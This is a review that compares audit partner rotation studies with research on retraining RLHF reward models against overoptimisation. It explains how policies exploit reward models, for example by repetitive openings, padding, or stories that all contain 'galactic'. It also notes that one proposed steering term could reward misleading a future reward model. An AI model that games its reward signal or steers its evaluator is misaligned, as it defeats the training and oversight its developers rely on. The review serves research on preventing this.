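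Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, used these records for 6,341 company-years from 2006 to 2010. Corrections were significantly more common in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The researchers think the departing partner corrects the accounts before a colleague sees them, and the new partner then finds problems the old one missed.

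Corrections are an imperfect measure because their number depends on how many errors the company makes as well as on how many the auditor catches. A manager might try a few doubtful figures on a new partner to see what gets through. Corrections would then rise in the first year even if the new partner was no better than the old one. This explanation works less well for the departing partner's last year, when the manager knows what to expect.

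In *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014) also found that audits improved at 273 listed Chinese companies in the three years after a mandatory partner change. The improvement was largest in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing audit firms. They found no improvement where legal institutions were stronger, so rotation might achieve less in the United States.

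Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, tested this with confidential data from the US audit regulator. The data cover 17,903 company-years from 2008 to 2014, with 3,333 clients of the six largest audit firms and 3,852 changes of partner. CPA Practice Advisor reports 2,385 mandatory changes. The data also include the hours that partners worked and the faults that government inspectors found in individual audits, which outsiders normally cannot see.

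Gipper and colleagues compared each client with itself over the partner's five-year term and found almost no effect of tenure. Accruals, later corrections to the accounts and inspectors' findings had no significant relationship with how long the partner had served. They calculate that their study was large enough to detect a change in accruals of 0.07% of assets per year. For a company with assets of 1,000 million, that would be 0.7 million a year, or 2.8 million between the partner's first year and fifth.

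The exception was that companies announced more corrections to earlier accounts in the first two years after a partner change. This may be a real benefit of a fresh look, since a new partner has less reason to protect old decisions. It also fits Singer and Zhang's finding about slow discovery. But in the published version, Gipper and colleagues found little support for fresh-look benefits on average.

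Audit firms work hard to make partner rotations go smoothly. Total hours rise in a new partner's first two years, while fees fall in the first year and then recover. At large clients, the incoming partner often "shadows" the outgoing one. In the outgoing partner's final year, total partner hours rise, but the lead partner's hours fall. Shadowing makes the handover easier but might also pass on the old partner's blind spots, although the results for audit quality were similar at large and small clients.

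About 38% of the partner changes came before the five-year limit. Some had ordinary explanations such as retirement or promotion. Unexplained changes were more likely after inspectors had found a fault in the audit, especially a serious one, or when the company had to correct its accounts. In these cases, audit firms seem to have replaced partners because of evidence that something had gone wrong, before any deadline required it.

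These early changes also make older research less reliable. *Do Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality* (Biswas, Carey and Fu, 2025) describes a 2014 study of 527 US companies, in which Litt and colleagues found worse accounts after partner rotation. Partners' names weren't public at the time, so Litt and colleagues assumed that every partner served exactly five years. If more than a third of changes come early, many of the rotations in that study probably happened in a different year from the one assumed.

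Biswas and colleagues studied Australia, where audit reports name the partner. Across 25,756 company-years from 2004 to 2023, they found that accruals quality did not change after a partner rotation, whether mandatory or voluntary, or over the rest of the partner's term. Unlike Gipper and colleagues, they included small audit firms, which have fewer resources for managing a handover.

Neither study can show what happens after year five, because the law doesn't let partners stay longer. Steady audit quality over those five years could therefore mean that the limit works or that it is unnecessary. Australian research from before the limit found worse audits when a partner had served more than seven years, mainly at smaller audit firms. Gipper and colleagues say their result doesn't show that five years is the right limit.

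Both studies found larger effects when the whole audit firm changed. In the United States, a new firm was more likely to warn of weak financial controls at companies that later had to correct their accounts, and inspectors were more likely to find faults in its work. This fits DeAngelo's distinction between reporting problems and finding them. In Australia, accruals quality improved in the new firm's second to fifth years, but not in its first.

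But companies chose nearly all of these changes of firm. If they switched after an unusually bad year, the accounts might have recovered anyway.

### Counting 128 studies

Florio's review covers research published from 2000 to 2022. A search returned 604 articles, and Florio kept 128 that contained evidence on mandatory rotation. Two research assistants then classified each by whether it was favourable to rotation.

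| Assessment of rotation | All studies | Studies of audit quality |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 43 | 32 |
| Unfavourable | 41 | 29 |
| Neutral | 33 | 22 |
| Mixed (firm and partner rotation differ) | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 128 | 92 |

The count of 43 against 41 doesn't show that rotation makes no difference, because it doesn't measure the size of any effect and it weights every study equally. The smallest survey in the review had 21 participants, while the largest studies of company records covered about 87,000 company-years.

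Counting studies can also hide a real effect. Suppose rotation does harm audits, but each study has only a 30% chance of detecting the harm. About 70 of 100 studies will then report no significant effect, and a reader who goes by the majority will conclude that rotation is harmless. More studies of the same kind make it more likely that the majority will be wrong. This is a realistic worry because accruals are a noisy measure.

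Only 28 of the 80 firm-rotation studies come from places that required rotation, and Florio found these more favourable to rotation than the rest. The selection problem could explain much of the difference, because studies from places without a rule often rely on tenure, which makes long relationships look better than rotation. However, Florio notes exceptions in South Korea and Indonesia, where studies found worse audits under firm rotation.

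Florio's summary of the Italian research also wrongly credits Cameran, Francis and colleagues with finding that audits improved only at companies whose auditor was outside the Big Four. That result came from Corbella and colleagues, whose paper Florio co-wrote. Cameran, Francis and colleagues found that audits got worse, which contradicts Florio's statement that studies of company records in Italy found no negative effect. Their data came from large audit firms, as Florio mentions elsewhere in the review. If the assistants counted this paper as favourable, correcting the error would change the totals from 43 against 41 to 42 against 42.

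A meta-analysis improves on counting studies by combining their effect sizes, usually with more weight on the more precise studies. Chihi and Casta (2014), in *Auditor rotation and audit quality*, did this for 43 studies and found that rotation within the audit firm was important in reducing discretionary accruals, and that audit quality was higher where rotation was voluntary. Their work predates more than half the studies in Florio's review, as well as the evidence from Gipper and colleagues and from Biswas and colleagues that partner rotation changes little.

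Combining studies also can't remove a bias they share. If most of them compare companies that chose to keep their auditors with companies that chose to switch, the average will be more precise but just as biased. A new meta-analysis would be more useful if it included only auditor changes required by law, even if that left just a few dozen studies.

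## Retraining reward models at intervals on fresh preference labels

Audit researchers can rarely choose which companies change auditors, whereas reward model researchers can train the same policy several times and vary only the refresh, which gives much cleaner comparisons. Their experiments mostly favour retraining. A reward model trained on labels for the policy's recent answers is harder to exploit, even with no more labels than its predecessor had, and keeping the old labels too can improve it further. But the largest policy tested has 9 billion parameters, and all of the experiments simulate the human labellers.

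The standard method is iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers repeat the whole cycle, each time with labels on the policy's latest answers.

### One round of the cycle

Wolf and colleagues tested this cycle with a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 or 160 million. A gold model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers.

1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions. In the first round, this is the starting policy, which has only learned to imitate example answers.
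2. The gold model marks the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers choose which labels to use, from this round and earlier ones, and train a new reward model on them.
4. They use the new reward model alone or combine it with earlier ones.
5. They choose a starting point for the policy and train it for 6,000 steps.

Every new reward model starts from the same base model, so it can inherit its predecessor's labels but not its parameters.

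Steps 3 to 5 each involve a choice.

| Choice | Options tested |
|---|---|
| Labels | The newest 1,000; all labels so far; a sample of 1,000 drawn equally from every round |
| Reward model | The newest; the average score of all so far; the lowest score of all so far; one model with averaged parameters |
| Policy's starting point | The original starting policy; the latest policy; a blend |

They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every combination, and measured the gold score on 2,000 instructions that neither model had seen in training.

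### New labels and more labels

In the first round, the gold score rose and then fell, as Gao and colleagues had described. It dropped below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. In the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at those distances, whichever labels the reward model had learned from. In the runs the table covers, the policy always restarted from the original policy and trained against only the newest reward model.

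| Reward model | Number of labels | Answers behind the labels | Gold score far from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1,000 | Starting policy | Negative |
| Round 4, newest labels | 1,000 | Policy from round 3 | Positive |
| Round 4, sampled labels | 1,000 | Policies from all rounds | Positive, slightly better |
| Round 4, all labels | 4,000 | Policies from all rounds | Positive, best |

The first two reward models were trained on the same number of labels, yet the second held up much better, so some of the benefit must come from labelling newer answers and not just from more data. This comparison is a little weaker than the others because the researchers had enough computing time for only four seeds with the newest labels.

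Pooling all the labels did best, with its clearest lead between 50 and 200 nats, but it also gave the reward model four times as many labels. To find out how much the labels' age matters here, researchers would need to compare the pooled model with one trained on 4,000 labels for the starting policy's answers. If that model did nearly as well, developers could skip the later rounds and label more at the beginning.

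The number of labels probably matters a great deal at this scale, because each round added only 1,000, and Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 to do much better than chance. A developer who already has 100,000 labels might gain much less from keeping a few thousand old ones.

The sampled labels could include several pairs of answers to one instruction and none to another. Including each instruction exactly once helped only slightly, so patchy coverage doesn't explain why sampling did worse than pooling.

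Average scores can hide problems among the highest-scoring answers, which influence the policy most. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distribution of the reward model's scores with the gold model's, after putting both on the same scale. In every round, the mismatch grew again as the policy moved far from its starting point, and it grew fastest in the first round. A fixed reward model gets worse as the policy trains against it, so k is positive in the earlier model of how often to change evaluators. Italian auditors, by contrast, seemed to improve until their ninth year.

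Gains flattened after three rounds for most methods, and a little overoptimisation remained after four, which more rounds might not remove. Ideally, the process would end with a reward model that retraining leaves unchanged, even after a policy has trained against it. A theorem guarantees steady progress towards such a model if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally violates this condition, since a slight change in scores can make a very different answer the best one.

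### Keeping the old reward models

Developers can keep the old reward models and combine their scores instead of keeping old labels. With reward models of 70 million parameters, this was not significantly better than using the newest one alone. In the fourth round, three of the four scores came from reward models that had not been trained on the newest answers, which may be why they added so little.

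Taking the average or the lowest score worked much better with reward models of 160 million parameters, and by the fourth round both methods performed almost as well as pooling the labels. Both methods need more computation with every round, because every reward model so far has to score each answer. Averaging the models' parameters avoids this by producing a single model, and it performed about as well as averaging the scores in the experiments with the smaller models.

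If doubling the reward model's size can change which methods look worthwhile, we should be cautious about applying any of these rankings to reward models with billions of parameters.

### Where to restart the policy

Restarting the policy from the original starting point in each round was the most reliable choice, although it discards everything the policy learned in the previous round, including the useful parts. Policies that continued from where they had stopped overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. With labels sampled in the same way, policies that restarted improved in every round.

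A better reward model was therefore not enough to repair a policy that had already exploited an earlier one. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning the policy's answers had become less varied after so much training. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy still sometimes produces. If nearly every answer contains the same trick, the new reward model has few better answers to reward.

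The blend is a compromise between the two approaches:

new starting point = (1 − η) × previous starting point + η × latest policy

The formula applies to the models' parameters, with η between 0 and 1. At η = 1, the policy simply continues. Blended policies improved steadily on average, especially with the larger reward model, but the runs with the worst overoptimisation didn't recover.

Developers who have saved an earlier version of a policy can restart training from it, which removes what the policy has since learned about exploiting the old reward model's flaws. Regulators can replace an auditor, but they can't make the company's managers forget which records the old auditor never checked.

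### Why a reward model fitted to old answers is wrong for new ones

More labels can't fully solve the problem if they all describe answers unlike those the reward model has to score. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains this as covariate shift, where a model's inputs in use differ from those in its training data.

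Suppose an answer's true quality depends only on its length and equals 4x − x², where x is the length in hundreds of words. Quality peaks at 200 words and falls to 0 at 400 words, the same as for an empty answer. The reward model can only fit a straight line.

The starting policy writes answers of around 100 words. In that range, longer answers are better, and the best-fitting line rises by 2 points for every extra hundred words. A policy trained against this line will keep lengthening its answers well past 200 words. But for answers of around 300 words, the best-fitting line falls by 2 points per hundred words, so the old line's slope has the wrong sign there. Collecting a million more labels on short answers would not correct this, because it would only make the estimate of the old line more precise.

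Ackermann and colleagues state the general argument as follows. Let L(θ) be the average error of a reward model with parameters θ on the current policy's answers. Let θ° be the best parameters for the starting policy's answers and θ* the best for the current policy's. Then

L(θ°) ≥ L(θ*)

by definition, and normally the two are equal only at the first step of training. Unlimited labels on old answers lead to θ°, so the gap remains however many of them developers collect.

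The argument assumes that the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly. If it could fit the curve in the example, the same parameters would be best for both short and long answers. Larger reward models should therefore be less affected by covariate shift, but they still need enough labels to learn the curve for answers the starting policy rarely produces.

Covariate shift explains why 1,000 labels on recent answers worked better than 1,000 on old ones. Pooling old and new labels did best, though covariate shift might seem to imply that old labels should count for less. This may be because the policy went back to the start in each round. Such a policy writes the old kinds of answers again before it reaches the new ones, so its reward model has to be accurate on both. Old labels might be much less useful for a policy that never restarts.

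### Reweighting old labels

New labels are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues tried to correct the reward model without them. They keep the old pairs of answers but give more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to write. The weight of a pair is

w = (π(A) × π(B)) / (π₀(A) × π₀(B))

where π and π₀ are again the probabilities under the current and the starting policy. If the current policy is four times as likely to write answer A and half as likely to write answer B, the pair counts double. In theory, as the number of labels grows, a reward model trained with these weights approaches θ*.

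In the length example, this means relying on the few 300-word answers that the starting policy wrote. If only three among thousands are that long, the whole fit depends on three labels. To avoid such extremes, the researchers raise every weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.014. They also limit the weights in a second way.

In one study, researchers trained the policy in two or three stages and retrained the reward model between stages, after every 100,000 training samples. A gold model with 8 billion parameters then compared the policy's answers with reference answers. In a summarisation task, three stages raised the win rate of a policy with 1 billion parameters from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds. For a policy with 6.9 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 64.9% to 79.8% with one seed. Gains in a chatbot task were only about three percentage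 points. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, supplied the labels and judged the results, the summarisation win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

However, reweighting may explain little of the improvement. After each stage, the method also moves the reference point of the KL penalty, so the policy is penalized for its distance from the latest policy rather than the original one. These results come from testing the parts separately, with one seed each.

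| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.6% |
| Resetting part of the training algorithm | 60.0% |
| Moving the KL reference point, same reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained in three stages, without any change to the reward model. In another test, the researchers varied the power from 0.001 to 0.03, and the win rate ranged from 70.0% to 74.4% with no clear pattern. If the weights mattered much, making them 30 times stronger on a logarithmic scale should have had a more visible effect. Retraining with equal weights would be the most direct check.

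A weaker KL penalty can't be the whole explanation either. Ordinary training improved when the researchers tuned the strength of the penalty, but it never matched the full method.

### How often to retrain

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared different retraining intervals directly, with the same number of labels for each. The Google DeepMind team used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model as the policy. Their simulated labeller was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human preferences. It sampled its choice between two answers from Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it was sometimes inconsistent, as people are.

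Labels arrived in batches of 64, up to a total of about 200,000.

| Method | When the reward model changes | What happens to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Never, after one training on labels for the starting policy's answers | Trains once |
| Periodic | Every 400 batches (25,600 labels), retrained on all labels so far | Restarts from the beginning each time |
| Online | After every batch | Continues, with a small update each time |
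| Online with exploration | After every batch | Continues, while the method also chooses the most informative pairs to label |

In the last method, the reward model has 100 small add-on networks that each make a prediction. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, and the labeller sees the pair on which those predictions vary most. This avoids pairs such as "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which would teach the reward model almost nothing.

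All three alternatives did much better than offline training. The last did best, matching offline training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. That tenfold reduction in labels reflects both continuous updates and better-chosen questions, so it overstates the benefit of retraining alone. Offline training also had some protection against overoptimisation, since the researchers kept whichever saved version of the policy did best on test prompts.

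The clearest evidence that new labels help is that periodic training outperforms offline training. The two methods use the same number of labels and nearly the same training procedure, and differ mainly in which policy wrote the answers. The comparison therefore addresses a problem in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, which confused the effect of new labels with the effect of more labels. The online methods change more than the interval. For example, they train the policy on the best- and worst-scoring of 16 answers, while offline training uses random pairs.

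Asghari and colleagues expect that by the time the online method has a million labels, offline training would need 1,000 times as many to match it. They get this figure by fitting a curve to each method's results and extending it. For offline training, that means predicting the results of a billion labels from experiments with 200,000, so the figure is best treated as a guess.

The Google DeepMind researchers report that more frequent retraining brings more benefit but takes more computation. Ackermann and colleagues instead got better results from retraining after every 100,000 samples than after every 50,000 or 25,000. Two differences between the experiments could explain this. Ackermann and colleagues retrained without new labels, so each refresh had less to offer. Retraining also caused a disruption much like a new auditor's first year, because their training algorithm forecasts the scores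 a policy will get and has to relearn that forecast whenever the reward model changes. The Google DeepMind method doesn't use such a forecast.

The online policies also never restarted, though continuing without a restart went very badly for Wolf and colleagues. The interval between corrections may explain the difference. Wolf and colleagues' policies trained for 6,000 steps against each reward model before anyone corrected it, while the online reward model learned from new labels after every batch. But frequent correction alone wasn't enough. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed, and Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the signal that trains the policy.

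### When retraining reinforces errors

A policy influences its future reward model because its answers become that model's training data. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that this can make repeated retraining fail. The policy finds answers that the reward model overrates, these answers fill the next training set, and the retrained model's errors can get worse. In their small simulations, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. Training such a model to fit the latest answers may create errors on other answers, which the policy then moves toward.

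They model the process as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds. A policy that looked ahead would maximise

current score + steering term

where the steering term measures how a label on this answer would change the reward model's later scores. Ordinary iterated training leaves it out. In a simplified form, the steering term is

−(score − true quality) × sensitivity

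and sensitivity measures how easily training moves the score. The correction lowers the reward for answers that the reward model overrates and raises it for those it underrates.

Nobody knows an answer's true quality during real training, so Gauthier and colleagues also propose an estimate. If a reward model's score for an answer falls after retraining, the previous version was probably overrating it, and the method subtracts a little more from the score. Auditors could similarly look harder at any item that a new auditor valued lower than the old one did.

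They tested both versions on a policy with 1 billion parameters over 500 rounds, then had another language model compare the results on 817 questions. Excluding ties, the version with access to the true preferences won 63.2% of comparisons against ordinary iterated training. The version that must estimate them won only 54.6% (242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties). The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057.

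These results show that ordinary iterated training leaves room for improvement. The experiment didn't compare it with keeping one reward model throughout, so we can't tell whether it did worse. The setup also made problems more likely than usual. To save computing time, the researchers trained only the reward model's final layer, and one simulation kept only the last 50 samples. Wolf and colleagues retrained whole reward models and got their best results when they kept every label.

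The full steering term could have an unwelcome side effect because it gives credit for any answer whose label would raise the policy's later scores, even by misleading the reward model about other answers. Regulators would worry about a company that tried to influence its next auditor in this way. The simplified form largely avoids the problem because it considers only the effect on the answer's own score.

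Fresh labels can also reinforce an error when human labellers are wrong, for instance about a confident answer with a subtle mistake. If the policy learns to write such answers and people prefer them, every new round of labels will confirm the error, and changing the retraining interval won't help. None of these simulations can reveal this problem, because they treat the gold model as right by definition.

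### When people's preferences change

Unlike people, simulated labellers also keep the same standards from the first round to the last. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) distinguish a reward model that a policy has exploited from one that has become outdated because preferences have changed. They note that a KL penalty fixes neither problem.

The main experiments on changing preferences come from Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*. They let the Bradley-Terry scores depend on time and give each label a weight of

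γ^(T − t − 1)

where t is the time step of the label, T is the present and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a label loses half its weight about every 14 steps, and one from 50 steps ago keeps about 8%. They applied these weights to direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model, but the same formula works for training a reward model.

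To simulate a change of taste, the researchers labelled the early part of a dataset with one existing reward model and the later part with another, then tested whether the policy, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, had learned the later preferences. Ordinary training treats both sets of labels as equally valid. When the change came late and reversed a large share of the preferences, most of the labels were out of date, and giving the older labels less weight raised accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points. When preferences didn't change, doing so did no harm.

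A milder test used survey answers from different countries. The preferences shifted gradually from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Accuracy was above 60% with discounting and around 55% without it. Adding the date to each prompt hardly helped.

Discounting works best when developers know how fast preferences are changing. In some experiments where preferences changed suddenly, Son and colleagues set γ using the date of the change, which a real developer wouldn't know. But in a smaller synthetic test, values of γ from 0.5 to 0.9 all led to similar final accuracy.

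Wolf and colleagues found that developers should keep all their old labels, while these results support giving them less weight. Both can be right, because labels become outdated in two ways. If only the policy has changed, an old label is still correct, but it applies to an answer the policy may no longer write. If people have changed their minds, the label itself is wrong. An auditor's old files can be outdated in the same two ways. Some describe a factory the company has since sold, and others apply an accounting rule that no longer exists.

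Developers can find out which problem they have by asking people to relabel a few hundred old pairs. If the new labels agree with the old ones about as often as two labellers normally agree with each other, the old labels are still worth keeping. If agreement has dropped, it makes sense to give the old labels less weight, and repeating the check on labels of different ages would show how quickly agreement falls.

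## Updating a reward model during training and repairing its known flaws

Rounds of fresh labelling cost money and interrupt training, so developers have looked for cheaper ways to keep a reward model accurate. They can retrain it on examples of its known flaws, or update it continuously while the policy trains. In the experiments so far, repairing known flaws didn't stop overoptimisation. Continuous updating can produce a worse policy than a fixed reward model would, unless something outside the training loop keeps the scores accurate.

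### Retraining on flaws already found

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained a policy, a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient. The reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences rather than a gold model's. They estimated true quality with MindEval, a benchmark in which the policy talks to 50 simulated patients and a language model rates each conversation from 1 to 6.

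The reward model's score rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end. By then, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none. In a second task, short-story writing, nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

A single "Okay" does no harm, but the reward model scored each reply separately, and the policy never had to continue a conversation that contained its own repeated replies. Baldo and colleagues therefore had the policy continue a conversation with a simulated patient for up to four replies, and they included the earlier replies in the reward model's input. The MindEval score still rose and then fell.

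They also tried to repair the reward model. They had a list of 20 flaws that it seemed to encourage, along with many replies containing them, and used these to build about 15,000 new preference pairs. In each pair, the preferred reply had none of the listed flaws and scored above the 75th percentile under the old reward model. The rejected reply answered the same prompt but had at least one of the flaws. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original ones and trained a new reward model on the combined set.

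The new reward model's accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the old one. During policy training against the new model, the MindEval score again rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising.

The test accuracy is weak evidence of whether the repair worked. If the test pairs resemble the original training data, few of them contain the flaws that later appeared in most of the policy's replies. Accuracy on new pairs, each with one flawed and one flawless reply, would be more informative.

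Baldo and colleagues report that the flaws found with the new reward model mostly differed from the old ones, and conclude that a policy will probably find other ways to exploit a repaired model. But at least six of the 15 flaws on the new list closely match old ones, such as asking several questions at once or restating the patient's words at length before asking anything. The repair apparently failed to remove some of the flaws it targeted.

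One of the new flaws looks like an overcorrection. Some replies were a single word or fragment, such as "Night." Most flaws on the old list involved padding, so the new pairs may have taught the reward model that shorter replies are better.

The repair was also weaker than a new round of labelling, because no psychologist judged the new pairs. A language-model judge flagged replies with flaws, and the old reward model's scores determined which unflagged replies were good enough to prefer. Any flaw missing from the list could therefore pass into the new reward model.

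Suppose 20% of replies have a flaw that nobody has noticed, and the old reward model scores half of those replies in the top quarter. Flawed replies then make up 40% of the top quarter. If preferred replies are drawn from that quarter and 20% of rejected replies have the flaw, the preferred reply alone has it in 32% of pairs and the rejected reply alone in 12%. Training on the new pairs would therefore train the reward model to favour the flaw.

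### Adding penalties as flaws appear

Baldo and colleagues' own method, Dynalize, keeps the old reward model and subtracts penalties from its scores:

training reward = r(answer) − λ × (number of active penalties that apply to the answer)

With λ set to 0.5, a reply with a score of 1.4 and two flaws drops to 0.4, so a flawless reply with a score of 0.9 now beats it.

The list of penalties starts empty and changes during training.

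1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers, marked by whether the reward model scored them above or below the average for their prompt.
2. It looks for flaws in the high-scoring answers and can add one penalty to the list, provided it finds the flaw in answers to at least two prompts.
3. A smaller language model checks every new answer against the list.
4. A penalty is dropped once none of the sampled answers trigger it.

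The search for flaws runs in the background, so training doesn't have to pause.

Developers need to catch a flaw while the policy still writes some answers without it. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the training algorithm reinforces those with above-average rewards. If 15 of the 16 begin with "Okay", a penalty for that opening gives the exception an advantage of about 0.47. If all 16 do, the penalty lowers every reward equally and has no effect. Wolf and colleagues' policies had a similar problem when training continued after their answers had become too alike.

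| Training reward | Counselling, best score | Counselling, final score | Stories, best score | Stories, final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Reward model with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties helped in both tasks. The language model that wrote them also scored the benchmarks, which could have biased the results, but ratings of the same counselling conversations by two other models showed gaps at least as large. A simpler remedy would be to stop ordinary training at its best point. When each counselling run is compared at its best, the advantage of penalties falls from 0.43 to 0.23, but developers need a trustworthy benchmark to know when to stop.

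Late in training, the penalties most improved how natural and unrepetitive the replies were, with an average rating of 3.66, compared with 2.52 without penalties. Clinical accuracy improved by only 0.19, so the penalties mainly removed verbal habits and did less for the substance of the counselling.

In the simple model of how often to change evaluators, penalties are a change that loses very little, because the reward model keeps everything it learned from the psychologists. The risk is that a penalty overrides something the reward model had learned correctly. For example, one penalty applies to unrequested explanations of how a symptom affects the rest of a patient's life. Psychologists might prefer some of those explanations, and a developer could find out by asking them to compare a few hundred replies with and without them.

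The method can't prevent a flaw that hasn't appeared yet, and checking every answer takes extra computation. But it doesn't require a new reward model or a restart of the policy.

### How updating can destroy accuracy

Penalties leave the reward model itself unchanged. Updating the model during training is riskier, even when every new label is correct, as Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*. (This is a different Gao from the one who studied overoptimisation with Schulman and Hilton.)

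In one study, small language models were trained to solve maths problems. The reward model scored each unfinished solution by how likely the current policy was to complete it correctly. A promising start may therefore score low if a weak policy is likely to make a mistake later, and much higher once the policy has improved. Even a perfect reward model of this kind becomes outdated as the policy changes. New labels take very little effort to produce, because a program can check each final answer.

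In an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, simply training the reward model on each new batch of answers quickly drove its accuracy towards chance, and the policy did worse than one trained against a frozen reward model. Gao, Chen and colleagues attribute the instability to imbalanced labels. Nearly every answer to an easy problem is correct, so the reward model can fit the labels by scoring every answer highly, without learning to recognise mistakes.

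They correct the imbalance in two ways. If μ is the share of a problem's answers that are correct, they give each correct answer a weight of 1 − μ and each wrong answer a weight of μ. They also add log(μ / (1 − μ)) to the score inside the training formula. The added term accounts for how easy the problem is, so the reward model only has to learn how one answer differs from another.

If a problem has nine correct answers and one wrong one, μ is 0.9. Each correct answer gets a weight of 0.1, the wrong one gets 0.9, and the added term is about 2.2. The table shows how strongly the labels push the scores up or down when every answer starts with a neutral score of zero. It omits the full formula's safety margin.

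| Method | Upward push from nine correct answers | Downward push from one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Weights only | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Added term only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.09 | 0.81 |

Without balancing, the upward push is nine times as strong as the downward one, so any feature the answers share earns a higher score. Either correction makes the two pushes equal. With both, the rarer kind of answer has most of the influence, which here is the wrong answer and on a hard problem would be the correct one. In the experiment, each correction alone stabilised training, and the combination worked best, outperforming the frozen reward model.

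The collapse may not be typical. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 15.4% on five maths benchmarks after unbalanced updates, 16.7% after balanced updates, and 14.5% after an ordinary run with only the check on final answers. Unbalanced updating therefore did no obvious damage there.

Developers who collect human preferences have less of this problem, since every pair contains one preferred and one rejected answer. Their sample can still be lopsided if nearly all the pairs differ in the same way, as Baldo and colleagues' repair pairs differed in padding.

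### Checkable answers as an anchor

An evaluator that learns from the policy's answers needs a standard that the policy can't change. For maths problems, that standard is the correct answer. *Cooper* (2025) updates the policy and the reward model together, relying on rule-based checks that are very reliable when they mark an answer as correct. The paper reports less exploitation of the reward model and better training overall.

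Checking an evaluator against final results does not fully determine how it scores. *ARCO* (2026) trains agents on multi-step tasks using a second model that writes grading criteria and scores each step. The step scores must add up to the observed result of the whole task, but many sets of scores have the same total, so the second model could meet this requirement with meaningless criteria. *ARCO* therefore also uses a KL penalty to keep the wording of the criteria close to where it started.

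The observed results keep the total accurate and the penalty keeps the criteria readable, but neither guarantees that the credit goes to the right step.

### Existing examples as an anchor

For many tasks, no program can check the answer, but developers may have good examples. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) used such examples to train a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. Their reward model scores unfinished videos in the generator's internal, compressed format, which is fast but very easy to exploit. When the reward model was fixed and nothing else restrained the generator, the videos began to blur around step 15 and collapsed by step 100.

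Updating the reward model without an anchor worked at first. In one run, the share of videos with clear movement rose from 68% to 90% by step 300, then fell to 19% by step 750. The generator had learned to make nearly static videos, which scored very well on frame-to-frame consistency.

Su and colleagues anchored both the reward model and the generator. The reward model continues to train on the generator's latest output, and also on pairs of existing videos from a preference dataset called VideoDPO, in which one video is better than the other. If it only had to tell existing videos from generated ones, it could rely on details unrelated to quality. With the pairs, it must also keep distinguishing good videos from bad ones.

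The generator's target also changed from a fixed score of 0.9. The reward model had given both existing and generated videos about 0.55, so the generator was always under pressure to raise its score. Under the new rule, a generated video only has to match the score of an existing video for the same prompt. It already did in 44% of training steps, so the reward model exerted no pressure in those steps. Another term in the formula encourages the two videos to have similar internal features.

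Su and colleagues trained the generator for 100 more steps with each target, starting from the same saved version each time. At the end, 57% of the videos had movement with the fixed target, 69% with the matching target, and 82% to 85% when they added the pull between features.

These results are good evidence that the anchors delay a collapse, though 100 steps is a short test. The evidence that they improve the videos overall is weaker. The average quality score in the main results is 84.05, compared with 81.38 for the original generator, but the two appendix runs that use all the anchors average only about 81.0 and 81.4.

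A matching target also limits what the policy can achieve, because once its output scores as well as the example, further improvement earns no more reward. This is sensible when the examples are better than anything the policy can produce, but it would hold back a policy that developers want to surpass the examples.

### A reward model as its own anchor

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, tried to improve a reward model without new labels or outside examples. They added a component that reads only the prompt and predicts the average score of the policy's answers. Answers that score above the prediction become good examples for the reward model, and those below it become bad ones. At first the method uses only answers whose scores are far from the prediction, then gradually adds those with closer scores.

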